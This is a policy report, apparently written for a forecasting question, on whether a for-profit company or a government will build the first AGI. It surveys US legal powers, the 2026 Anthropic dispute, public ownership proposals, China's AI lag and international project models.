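According to Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, Title I of the Act lets the president allocate scarce materials and services, and make businesses accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title II also let the president requisition private property, but Congress allowed it to expire in 1953. A president can therefore use the Act to make an AI laboratory put defence contracts first, but no longer to take it over.

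The Act's definition of "national defense", which the Mercatus Center quotes, covers energy production, homeland security and space as well as military programmes. A president would have little trouble fitting AGI into it. It is less clear what he could order a company to do. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that agencies regularly use the Act to have their orders filled first for things a company already sells. The power to make a company accept new work is much less tested, as is the power to allocate goods and services. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since, apart from redirecting medical supplies in the pandemic.

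On 24 February 2026, the day before Rozenshtein was writing, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei that he might invoke the Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that it is hard to see how a company could be both a supply-chain risk and so essential that the military must force it to sell.

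Whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic depends on what it demands. If the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits, Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training, the company would have a better case, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Federal rules normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech if courts treat training decisions as a kind of editing.

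An order to build AGI would resemble the retraining demand, since no company has AGI for sale. A reluctant company could reasonably object on that ground, and the government could reply that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. The company would probably have to obey while the dispute was in court, because the Act carries criminal penalties. Either way, its own employees would build the system and the forecasting question would resolve "yes".

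Anthropic refused, and that Friday Trump directed every federal agency to stop using its tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). The administration had used its power as a customer, which needs no special statute. In September, experts cited in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) were still warning that nobody had tested Cold War-era tools of this kind on frontier models.

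The threat may have worked on other companies. Rozenshtein reports that other leading laboratories had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had also agreed to them for classified work. He quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who observed that the government can get results just by having a power, without using it.

### What the government has made companies do

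The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act on AI companies only to collect information, relying on the Act's information-gathering powers rather than Title I. Companies had to report on their training runs and safety test results. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the start of the programme. Trump later rescinded the order behind the programme.

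The Trump administration has gone considerably further by using export controls. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that encouraged developers to show the government new models before release but, according to the law firm DWT (2026), expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic shut off access to both. Masnick (2026) says a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) prompted the controls, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told the government about it.

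Under US export controls, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. Anthropic could hardly check the citizenship of every customer, which is probably why it closed the models to everyone, including Americans.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request but without a formal order, and shared their names with officials. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. By then, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both laboratories, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

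The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that no statute authorizes. It accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos, but objects to the secrecy, since the White House reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in August and didn't publish it. "Licensing" seems a fair description of the summer's events, though an unwritten system that depends on companies' fear of further orders could be easier to drop than a formal one.

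On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Soon afterwards, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News, 2026) reported on a new AI task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

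The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on dates for four of its main goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December each company must have both an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

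Companies have other reasons to comply. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who sits on the task force, promised in an interview with The Information to use export controls and other executive powers against labs that don't cooperate (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Companies have good reason to believe him after what happened to Anthropic in June.

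These measures give officials influence over who can use a finished model, but officials don't decide when a training run starts or stops, and the government doesn't own the result. By the workshop's definition, no leading American laboratory is running a government-led project, and the events of 2026 haven't moved any research out of companies.

### Public shares in private companies

The government could also become a part owner, as it has often done recently. In August 2025 it bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, much of it from grants it had already promised the company. By November 2026 it had stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). Klaassen calls these deals "bids for control", unlike the company rescues of earlier crises.

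The government could take stakes in AI laboratories next. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) summarises news reports from June that Trump had been discussing a stake in OpenAI for more than a year, and that his officials had talked to other laboratories. Under the plans discussed, companies would give up shares voluntarily, and citizens might receive the income as dividends. The idea reportedly came from Sam Altman. A company that gives the government a small share of its profits may hope to get friendlier treatment or head off a larger demand.

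Senator Bernie Sanders made the larger demand on 18 June 2026, when he introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on big AI companies, payable in stock. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. These companies would have about 90 days to hand over the stock. A company with other businesses, such as Alphabet, would have to separate its AI work from them. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* adds that a company that didn't pay would owe a further $1 million, which is very little compared with the value of half of OpenAI.

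A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Sanders wants the commission to be able to block decisions that would hurt the public. He told reporters that Altman's idea of a public fund doesn't go far enough because it lacks this power.

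The bill might give the commission less power than a 50% stake would normally carry. At Anthropic, half of the Class A shares would carry at most about 25% of the general vote. The seven founders hold their majority through a single share, and it isn't obvious how a tax would take half of it. Unless the final law dealt with this, the founders could still win every general vote after the public owned half of the company.

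The money could also cause trouble. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, values the fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay out 5% a year:

$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American

According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund couldn't sell its shares, so its payments would have to come from the companies' dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. A commission that had promised every American $1,000 would have a strong reason to push them to become profitable, which could conflict with its duty to slow down dangerous work.

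Roll Call thought Sanders's bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Even if it did pass, a company half owned by the state can still be for-profit, because it can still pay profits to its owners, including the state. After General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the US Treasury owned about 61% of the new company, but people still saw it as a company rather than a government department. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) mentions Volkswagen and Renault as companies with part public ownership. So if the bill passed and OpenAI then built AGI, the question would still resolve "yes".

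Some free-market advocates oppose the proposals. Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that full ownership and small equity stakes rest on the same mistaken premise, that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. If the government co-owned AI companies, he says, officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and nobody would find out whether the rejected ones were better. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, worries about conflicts of interest, because the government would own part of companies that it also buys from, taxes and investigates.

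DeHaven's objection looks strong after the summer of 2026. If the government had owned a large stake in OpenAI in June, its decision to restrict Anthropic's models would have raised the value of its shares. Thierer's argument is harder to apply to a field where a few companies already make most of the decisions, although those companies do compete with each other.

### Nationalisation

The Constitution lets the government take private property if it pays "just compensation". A president probably can't do this alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. The requisition power in the Defense Production Act has also lapsed, so a president who wanted to nationalise a laboratory would need a new law, or an emergency serious enough to persuade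 the courts.

Taking over Anthropic would ordinarily be very expensive. Before its share sale, the company hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, about a fifth of annual federal spending. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests a cheaper method. In a company with one class of stock, a government could gain control by taking 51% of the shares. At Anthropic it could take just two shares, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's and the founders', which together control the company. Neither share carries any claim on profits, so a court might set the compensation far below $1.4 trillion.

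Porcaro admits that this approach would be novel, that shareholders would sue and that engineers might leave. The founders' share also expires after 90 days without enough founders behind it, so the government might soon lose what it had seized. Still, three months of board control could be long enough to stop a training run or copy a model.

If the plan worked, the government would run Anthropic while private investors still received all the profits. If Anthropic then built the first AGI, the state would control it, but under the Metaculus wording it could still count as built by a for-profit corporation. The answer would clearly be "no" only if the government moved the researchers into a public body, as it did with airport security screeners after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

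People who want nationalisation have different reasons for it. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that shouldn't belong to oligarchs, which is a reason to take over the most successful laboratories. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued more narrowly in the Guardian in August 2026 for nationalising laboratories that fail. Taking over only those laboratories would avoid much of the legal fight, since the owners of a bankrupt company have little left to defend.

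A government rescue of an AI laboratory would have a good precedent in Conrail. In 1976 the government combined several bankrupt railways in the Northeast into Conrail, ran it at a loss for some years, and sold it to the public in 1987. Congress had set Conrail up as a for-profit corporation, so even a rescued, publicly owned laboratory might count as a for-profit company under Metaculus's wording.

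The main objection to a rescue is that it would be unnecessary. In November 2025 David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. Sacks is probably right about a single failure, but if several laboratories failed at once, the survivors might not have the cash to take over the failed laboratories' data centres. Senator Sanders's bill would also forbid bailouts from its fund.

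### Banning private development

Most drastically, Congress could ban private AGI research and start a public project in its place. It did something close to this with nuclear technology in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a new federal commission ownership of all fissile material and the plants that produced it. Companies couldn't own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

If a government laboratory built AGI under such a ban, the answer would clearly be no, and this is the only one of the six routes designed to exclude companies. But contractors did most of the Atomic Energy Commission's work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and Union Carbide ran the main facilities at Oak Ridge. A public AGI monopoly would need thousands of skilled people quickly, and the easiest way to get them would be to contract with the laboratories it had just shut down.

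### Predictions of a Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state project. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he expected that by "late 26/27/28" a government project would be under way, with a trillion-dollar computing cluster, and the few hundred people at the centre of AGI research would have moved to a secure location. The earliest of those dates has arrived and no such move has been announced, but the other two are still ahead, so it is too soon to call him wrong. He was right that officials would come to treat frontier models as a security matter.

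Aschenbrenner was also vaguer about ownership than his critics sometimes suggest. He thought the government's relationship with the laboratories might look like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with a joint venture of laboratories, cloud companies and the government. In that case, his prediction could come true and the question could still resolve "yes".

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It proposed long-term federal contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority for their supplies under the Defense Production Act. Two years later Congress has not created the programme. Because it would have worked through contracts with companies, the programme would have affected who directed the work more than who did it.

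*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has the most detailed account of how officials might get involved. In the scenario, the Department of Defense starts contracting with the leading laboratory, a fictional company called OpenBrain, in late 2026. After Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027, the government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Officials consider nationalising OpenBrain, decide against it, and make plans to use the Defense Production Act to give the company its rivals' data centres.

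The US government has so far moved faster than the scenario predicted. The Pentagon's contracts came more than a year early, and in June 2026 the administration took two models off the market, while nothing comparable happens at that stage of the scenario. The scenario's main tests come in 2027. It forecasts AGI very soon and a highly alarmed government, but the decisive work still happens inside a company.

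Critics of these predictions make two main arguments. The first is that military importance doesn't usually lead to state ownership. The US military and its weapons factories depend on electricity, steel and computers, but the government mostly buys these from private suppliers and keeps only the last, secret steps of production to itself. If AGI is a general input like these, the government can add its own secrets to a commercial model. Nuclear weapons were different because the product itself was dangerous. AGI might be closer to nuclear weapons than to electricity, since anyone who stole a model's files would have nearly everything they needed to use it, but the government could respond to that risk by guarding the companies.

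The other argument against a state project is that it would provoke America's rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that China would try to stop the US from building a decisive weapon. It could see a giant secure data centre from space, and might sabotage it. That is a reason for the government not to start a project, but it might start one anyway, since governments have ignored stronger warnings before. The same risk applies to a private project that China believes is working for the Pentagon.

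### What might bring a takeover

The most plausible trigger for a takeover is a foreign government stealing a frontier model, or someone using one to carry out a major attack. Congress can act fast after a shock. Ten weeks after the September 2001 attacks, it passed a law creating a federal airport security agency, and a year later federal employees had replaced private screeners at almost every airport. But the agency could train new screeners in weeks, while a government that took over AGI research would depend on a few thousand particular people, many of whom could resign. The government would more likely put guards and officials inside the companies, as it does in *AI 2027*.

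A serious accident would probably lead to restrictions before it led to a takeover. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators tightened the rules for nuclear power and left the plants in private hands. The 2026 jailbreak was much less serious, but the government reacted the same way. An accident would also make a public project harder to defend, because voters who had just seen AI cause a disaster might not want the government to build stronger AI. Porcaro lists some cases in which officials might feel they had to seize the company itself, such as when a laboratory had produced a bioweapon or was close to finishing something it couldn't control.

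Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January, which gives Sanders's bill a better chance of a hearing, but it would still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of each house. The two parties' interests overlap most on modest public stakes in AI companies, which wouldn't change the answer to this report's question. Democrats may even limit the government's powers over AI companies. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected that the Defense Production Act wasn't meant for extorting American companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Phillips reported that the Act was due to expire in December 2026, and each renewal gives Congress a chance to narrow it.

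A long pause in training would probably favour a state project more than any of these, because a government mostly lacks time. The Army took charge of the atomic bomb programme in 1942 and tested a bomb three years later. Metaculus's estimate for AGI is a little over three years away, so a public laboratory that started now would have to match the Manhattan Project's pace while the companies kept developing their models. A two-year pause would give it time to recruit staff and build data centres. The companies would have to keep paying for chips they had already ordered, with no new models to sell. The weaker ones might become the failed companies that Schneier and Nathan Sanders want to nationalise.

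But Congress would have to design the pause with that in mind. The Center for American Progress wants the president to have a clear power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to court review. When a temporary restriction ended, the companies would still have their researchers and computers, and would normally resume where they left off.

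## China, other states and international projects

A pause that applied only to American companies would give Chinese laboratories, which are not far behind, time to catch up. If one of them built AGI first, the answer would depend on whether a Chinese company with close ties to the state counts as for-profit.

### How far behind China is

Every model to take the lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

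Raschka (2026) gives a newer measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counting each open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. The 29-day increase is only the time that had passed, since a model's lag grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it.

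Percentage gaps sound smaller and vary more. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% gap in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. On the index that Raschka used, the leading American model scored 368 and Kimi 337, a gap of about 8%. These percentages depend heavily on the test. If one model scores 97 out of 100 and another 94, the gap is only 3%, but the second model makes twice as many mistakes.

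The best evidence that China might overtake the US is a trend in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla used data on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Open-weight models, the strongest of which are mostly Chinese, were about 4.4 months behind. The closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, which is about 0.8 of a doubling. But the open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months and the closed models' every 5.5. If both trends continued, the open models would catch up in:

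0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

That would be the summer of 2027, well before Metaculus's date for AGI. A small change in either doubling time would change the date a lot. The calculation also covers only released models, while American laboratories keep stronger ones for internal use.

Chinese developers may also struggle to take the lead because they have partly relied on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation helps a developer stay close behind a rival, but it is hard to pass a rival by learning from what the rival has already released.

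In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI a combined 81% chance of building AGI first. That leaves at most 19% for developers outside the United States, and less after subtracting xAI, Meta and other American companies. (Google DeepMind is based in London but counts as American here because Alphabet owns it.) A 10–15% chance for the rest of the world seems reasonable, nearly all of it for China.

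### The rule on renting chips

US export controls have restricted China's purchases of advanced chips since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

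Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 units each, which is far too few to train a frontier model. An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several linked data centres, because their capacity is counted together. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

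The US government has been less strict about older chips. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. American companies' defences against distillation helped delay it, and the chip rule could push it into 2027.

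Slower releases would widen the gap even if each new model were no further behind at release than before. Suppose a developer is always two months behind on release day. With six months between releases, its lag grows from two months to eight before the next model arrives, an average of five. With 12 months between releases, the average is eight. Several Chinese developers release models at different times, so the country's overall lag would grow by less. "Dire" in the headline of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* may therefore be too strong, although losing both rented chips and distillation at once would be a serious setback.

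The controls might also affect who develops AGI in China. When computing power is scarce, officials have more reason to decide who gets it, and they might give most of it to one national project. So the controls make the first AGI less likely to be Chinese, and if it is Chinese, they may make it less likely to come from an independent company.

### Who owns the Chinese laboratories

The best-known Chinese developers are companies, while the state-backed laboratories are less prominent.

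| Developer | Legal form | Main owners or backers | For-profit by employer's legal form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Private company | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, with about 84% in early 2025 | Yes |
| Moonshot | Private company | Its founders, venture investors and Alibaba | Yes |
| Alibaba | Company listed in New York and Hong Kong | Public stockholders | Yes |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | Company listed in Hong Kong | Its founders, venture and state funds, public stockholders | Yes |
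| Beijing Academy of AI | Nonprofit | China's science ministry and Beijing's city government | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Public research institute | Mainly Shanghai's city government | No |

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang co-founded, and the fund's profits paid for its early research. DeepSeek gives its models away and has shown little interest in revenue, but it is still a company that can distribute profits to its owners. Moonshot is a more typical startup. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot for $800 million. Later funding rounds will have reduced that share. Alibaba also develops its own Qwen models and has paid its stockholders a dividend every year since 2023.

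Z.AI began at Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, and sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Investment funds belonging to several Chinese cities had already invested in it. In 2025 OpenAI said Z.AI had received more than $1.4 billion in state-backed investment, though OpenAI had an interest in portraying a competitor as an arm of the Chinese government.

The state-backed laboratories were once closer to the frontier. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of AI announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Only some of them were active at any one time, so the comparison overstates its advantage. Tang Jie, who led the project, co-founded Z.AI, and Yang Zhilin, who also worked on it, founded Moonshot. The academy now seems more important for the people it trained than for its own models.

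The Shanghai AI Laboratory built its large 2025 model, Intern-S1, on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A public laboratory that starts from a company's model could add something important, but is unlikely to be ahead of that company.

### What state influence changes

The Chinese state can influence a private company through a Communist Party committee, a state investment fund or a special share. None of these normally changes the company's legal form.

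The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and Chinese company law requires companies to accommodate the organisation's activities. At a state-owned company, the party committee discusses and decides major questions. At a private one, its formal role is to promote party policy and see that the company obeys the law, though it may have more influence in practice, especially if senior managers are on the committee. But the committee owns no shares and receives no profits, so the researchers are still "part of a for-profit corporation".

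Chinese state funds own shares in companies. In 2025 China set up a national AI fund with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and cities and provinces run many funds of their own. A minority stake makes the state one of the owners who may receive profits, as the US government is at Intel. A majority stake is harder to classify. State-controlled China Telecom is listed on the stock market, pays dividends and has trained a trillion-parameter model. If it built AGI, a judge could defensibly answer yes to each of Metaculus's questions on whether the builder is a for-profit corporation, a nationalised organisation or a government project.

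A special share, or "golden share", is typically a 1% stake with a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. A state-backed firm took one in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021, and the internet regulator's investment fund took one in an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. The state seems to use these shares mainly to control what people can read and watch. Like the single shares that control Anthropic, they separate power from profit, but they usually apply to a subsidiary instead of the whole company.

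The Chinese government can control a company without any of these. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares to the public two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. If the government thought a company was about to build AGI, it could presumably give that company orders just as quickly.

If the judge goes by ultimate control, a Chinese company is therefore a much weaker case than Alphabet or Meta. The workshop's test for a government-led project, which was about the US government, would be harder to meet because the government must control training as well as have a copy of the model. Having a copy means little if the model is open-weight, since anyone can download it. There is no public evidence that officials control individual training runs at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

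Suppose there is a 15% chance that AGI comes from outside the United States, and a 20% chance that such a developer would not count as for-profit by its legal form. That takes three percentage points off the overall chance of a for-profit developer:

15% × 20% = 3%

If the judge used ultimate control as the test and the 20% became 60%, the loss would be nine points. China affects the forecast only modestly either way, mainly because the US is ahead.

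### The Gulf and Europe

Outside the US and China, the United Arab Emirates has probably made the most serious government attempt to build large models. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's state-owned Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest open-weight models. Training it took roughly a fifth of the computation that Belfield gives for GPT-4, which had come out six months earlier. The 2025 Falcon-H1 models had at most 34 billion parameters, so the institute was no longer trying to match the largest models.

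A public university in Abu Dhabi released a reasoning model, K2 Think, in 2025 and, like the Shanghai AI Laboratory, built it on one of Alibaba's models. The Emirates has invested more in American companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment firm, has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, and the Emirati company G42 is building a huge data centre complex that OpenAI will use. If OpenAI or xAI builds the first AGI, the Emirates will own part of the company that built it.

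Europe's strongest developer, Mistral, is a French company with private investors. Europe's public projects have other aims. Mozilla praises the Swiss consortium behind Apertus for releasing the model's weights, data and training code so that the public can own and inspect them. OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres, launched in 2025 to build open models in European languages. Its budget of €37 million is less than the cost of a single frontier training run.

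In 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams, each led by a company, to build national AI models with public computing support. A state that wants its own AI may therefore still decide that companies should build it.

### A CERN for AI

Several proposals would have countries build AGI together. The best known is named after CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states contribute according to national income, and each has one vote on its council. Belfield explains that physicists needed a shared laboratory because particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries. The cost of frontier AI has risen in a similar way.

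A CERN for AI would pool governments' money to buy computers and hire researchers. It would belong to its member states and have no shareholders, so the answer to the forecasting question would clearly be no if it built the first AGI.

The main objection to a shared international laboratory is security. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, asks how a laboratory with staff from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, could stop spies from taking a model before it was safe to release. CERN doesn't have this problem because its physicists want other countries to have their results. Another difficulty is cost. CERN spends roughly $1.5 billion a year, which Anthropic now spends on computing in about two weeks. And unless countries also agreed to stop their own companies from building AGI, the laboratory would have to compete with those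 companies after starting behind them.

The European Union has followed the CERN model mostly in name. Belfield cites a 2024 report that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for a research programme inspired by CERN. In 2025 the Commission compared its planned AI gigafactories to CERN, but these will rent out computing power to companies and researchers rather than run one laboratory. It also started RAISE, a €107 million pilot to coordinate the use of AI in science.

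### An allied partnership

Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, and proposes instead that the United States and its allies work with companies. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for a US-led group of countries that share the cost. Countries that contribute more get more access to the technology and more chances for their firms to win contracts.

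The partnership would start by promising to buy the next generation of AI chips, since companies would already have ordered the current one. It would then use the chips to train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot worked, the members would pay for larger models and later bring the remaining private projects into the partnership, partly by having chipmakers sell to it first or even exclusively. The data centres would be in the United States, under government security. Allies could object or leave, but the US government would probably make the final decisions.

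Allies would have some bargaining power because they supply things the US needs, such as TSMC's chips from Taiwan and ASML's chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. Companies would join because they could still make a profit. Belfield considers outright nationalisation very unlikely, partly because buying the companies could cost trillions of dollars.

Belfield ranks this plan against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's judgements, but the one for feasibility is hard to dispute. The F-35 itself is notorious for delays and cost overruns, and if AGI is only a few years away, there may not be time for a pilot.

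Nobody has started such a partnership. In December 2025 the US and several allies signed the Pax Silica declaration on securing the supply of chips and minerals. This could make cooperation easier, but it doesn't involve training a model together. If the partnership went ahead, its researchers would probably keep working for companies, as Lockheed's engineers do, so the answer could still be yes under the Metaculus wording.

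*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research group Forethought, argues for more government control. If AGI quickly led to far more powerful AI, the organisation in charge could become something like a world government. Forethought thinks this possibility makes it more desirable for a coalition of democratic governments to lead the project, with fixed voting shares and a temporary agreement that they would renegotiate later. It says it holds these conclusions weakly and doesn't claim they outweigh every other consideration.

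Forethought also predicts that a government would step in if the first AGI project were private, so the choice is between a planned public project and a hasty one. This doesn't settle who would build AGI, because the government might intervene only after a for-profit company had already built it.

One precedent for Forethought's temporary agreement is Intelsat, a satellite organisation that the US and other countries set up in 1964. Members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use, and earned a return. An AGI project on this model would be hard to classify because it would be an intergovernmental body that paid profits to its owners. Intelsat later became a private company.

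### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would keep AGI inside one or more companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. In the version with a single American company, a foreign country might own up to 20%. The company might reserve shares with extra votes for founders and for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI.

The US government would still regulate the company and could block a dangerous product, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. To make this promise more believable, the company could put some of its data centres abroad. Bostrom also suggests that chips in American data centres could need regular approval signals from a group of countries. If enough of those countries thought the US had broken its promise, they could shut the data centres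 down.

Bostrom argues that investors would defend the company because they owned part of it, and that China would have less reason to race or sabotage if it shared in the profits. He also argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96. Global share ownership, which is also extremely unequal, scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

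This comparison works better for money than for power. Votes in AI companies such as Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta are much more concentrated than shares. Forethought adds that corporate boards were not designed to govern political power, and that a chief executive who controlled AGI might ignore the board.

The main objection is that the US government could break its promise when it mattered most. Bostrom accepts that even rivals who trusted the promise might keep their own projects, for fear that the US would restrict sales of its most capable AI. He argues only that they would have less incentive to keep them than if the US government or a privately held company built AGI. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models count against the idea that investors will protect a company, since they reportedly resulted from a warning by Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic.

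Of the three proposals, Bostrom's is the closest to what is already happening. He noted in 2025 that the existing system roughly resembled it, and since then both Anthropic and SpaceX have sold shares to the public. But Anthropic's public stockholders have almost no say in how the company is run, and the US government hasn't promised to leave AI companies in private hands. Senator Sanders's bill would take half of their stock.

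## Whether corporate form changes how a laboratory behaves

People care whether a for-profit company builds the first AGI mainly because they expect owners who want profits to make the work less careful. If a charity or a government would make the same decisions under the same pressures, whether the builder is for-profit would still affect who gets the money but would have little effect on the chance of a disaster.

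Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and finds that all three start from the idea that AI is too important to leave to purely corporate incentives. She concludes that they still choose money over mission when the two conflict, because they need investors to cover the rising cost of AI. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

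### The argument that profit makes laboratories race

Safety work takes time, and a company's rivals can use that time to win its customers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns of a "race to the bottom" in which laboratories sacrifice safety for the next product. Every laboratory might prefer that they all spend three more months on testing. But if only one does so, it alone may lose customers, while everyone benefits from the lower risk.

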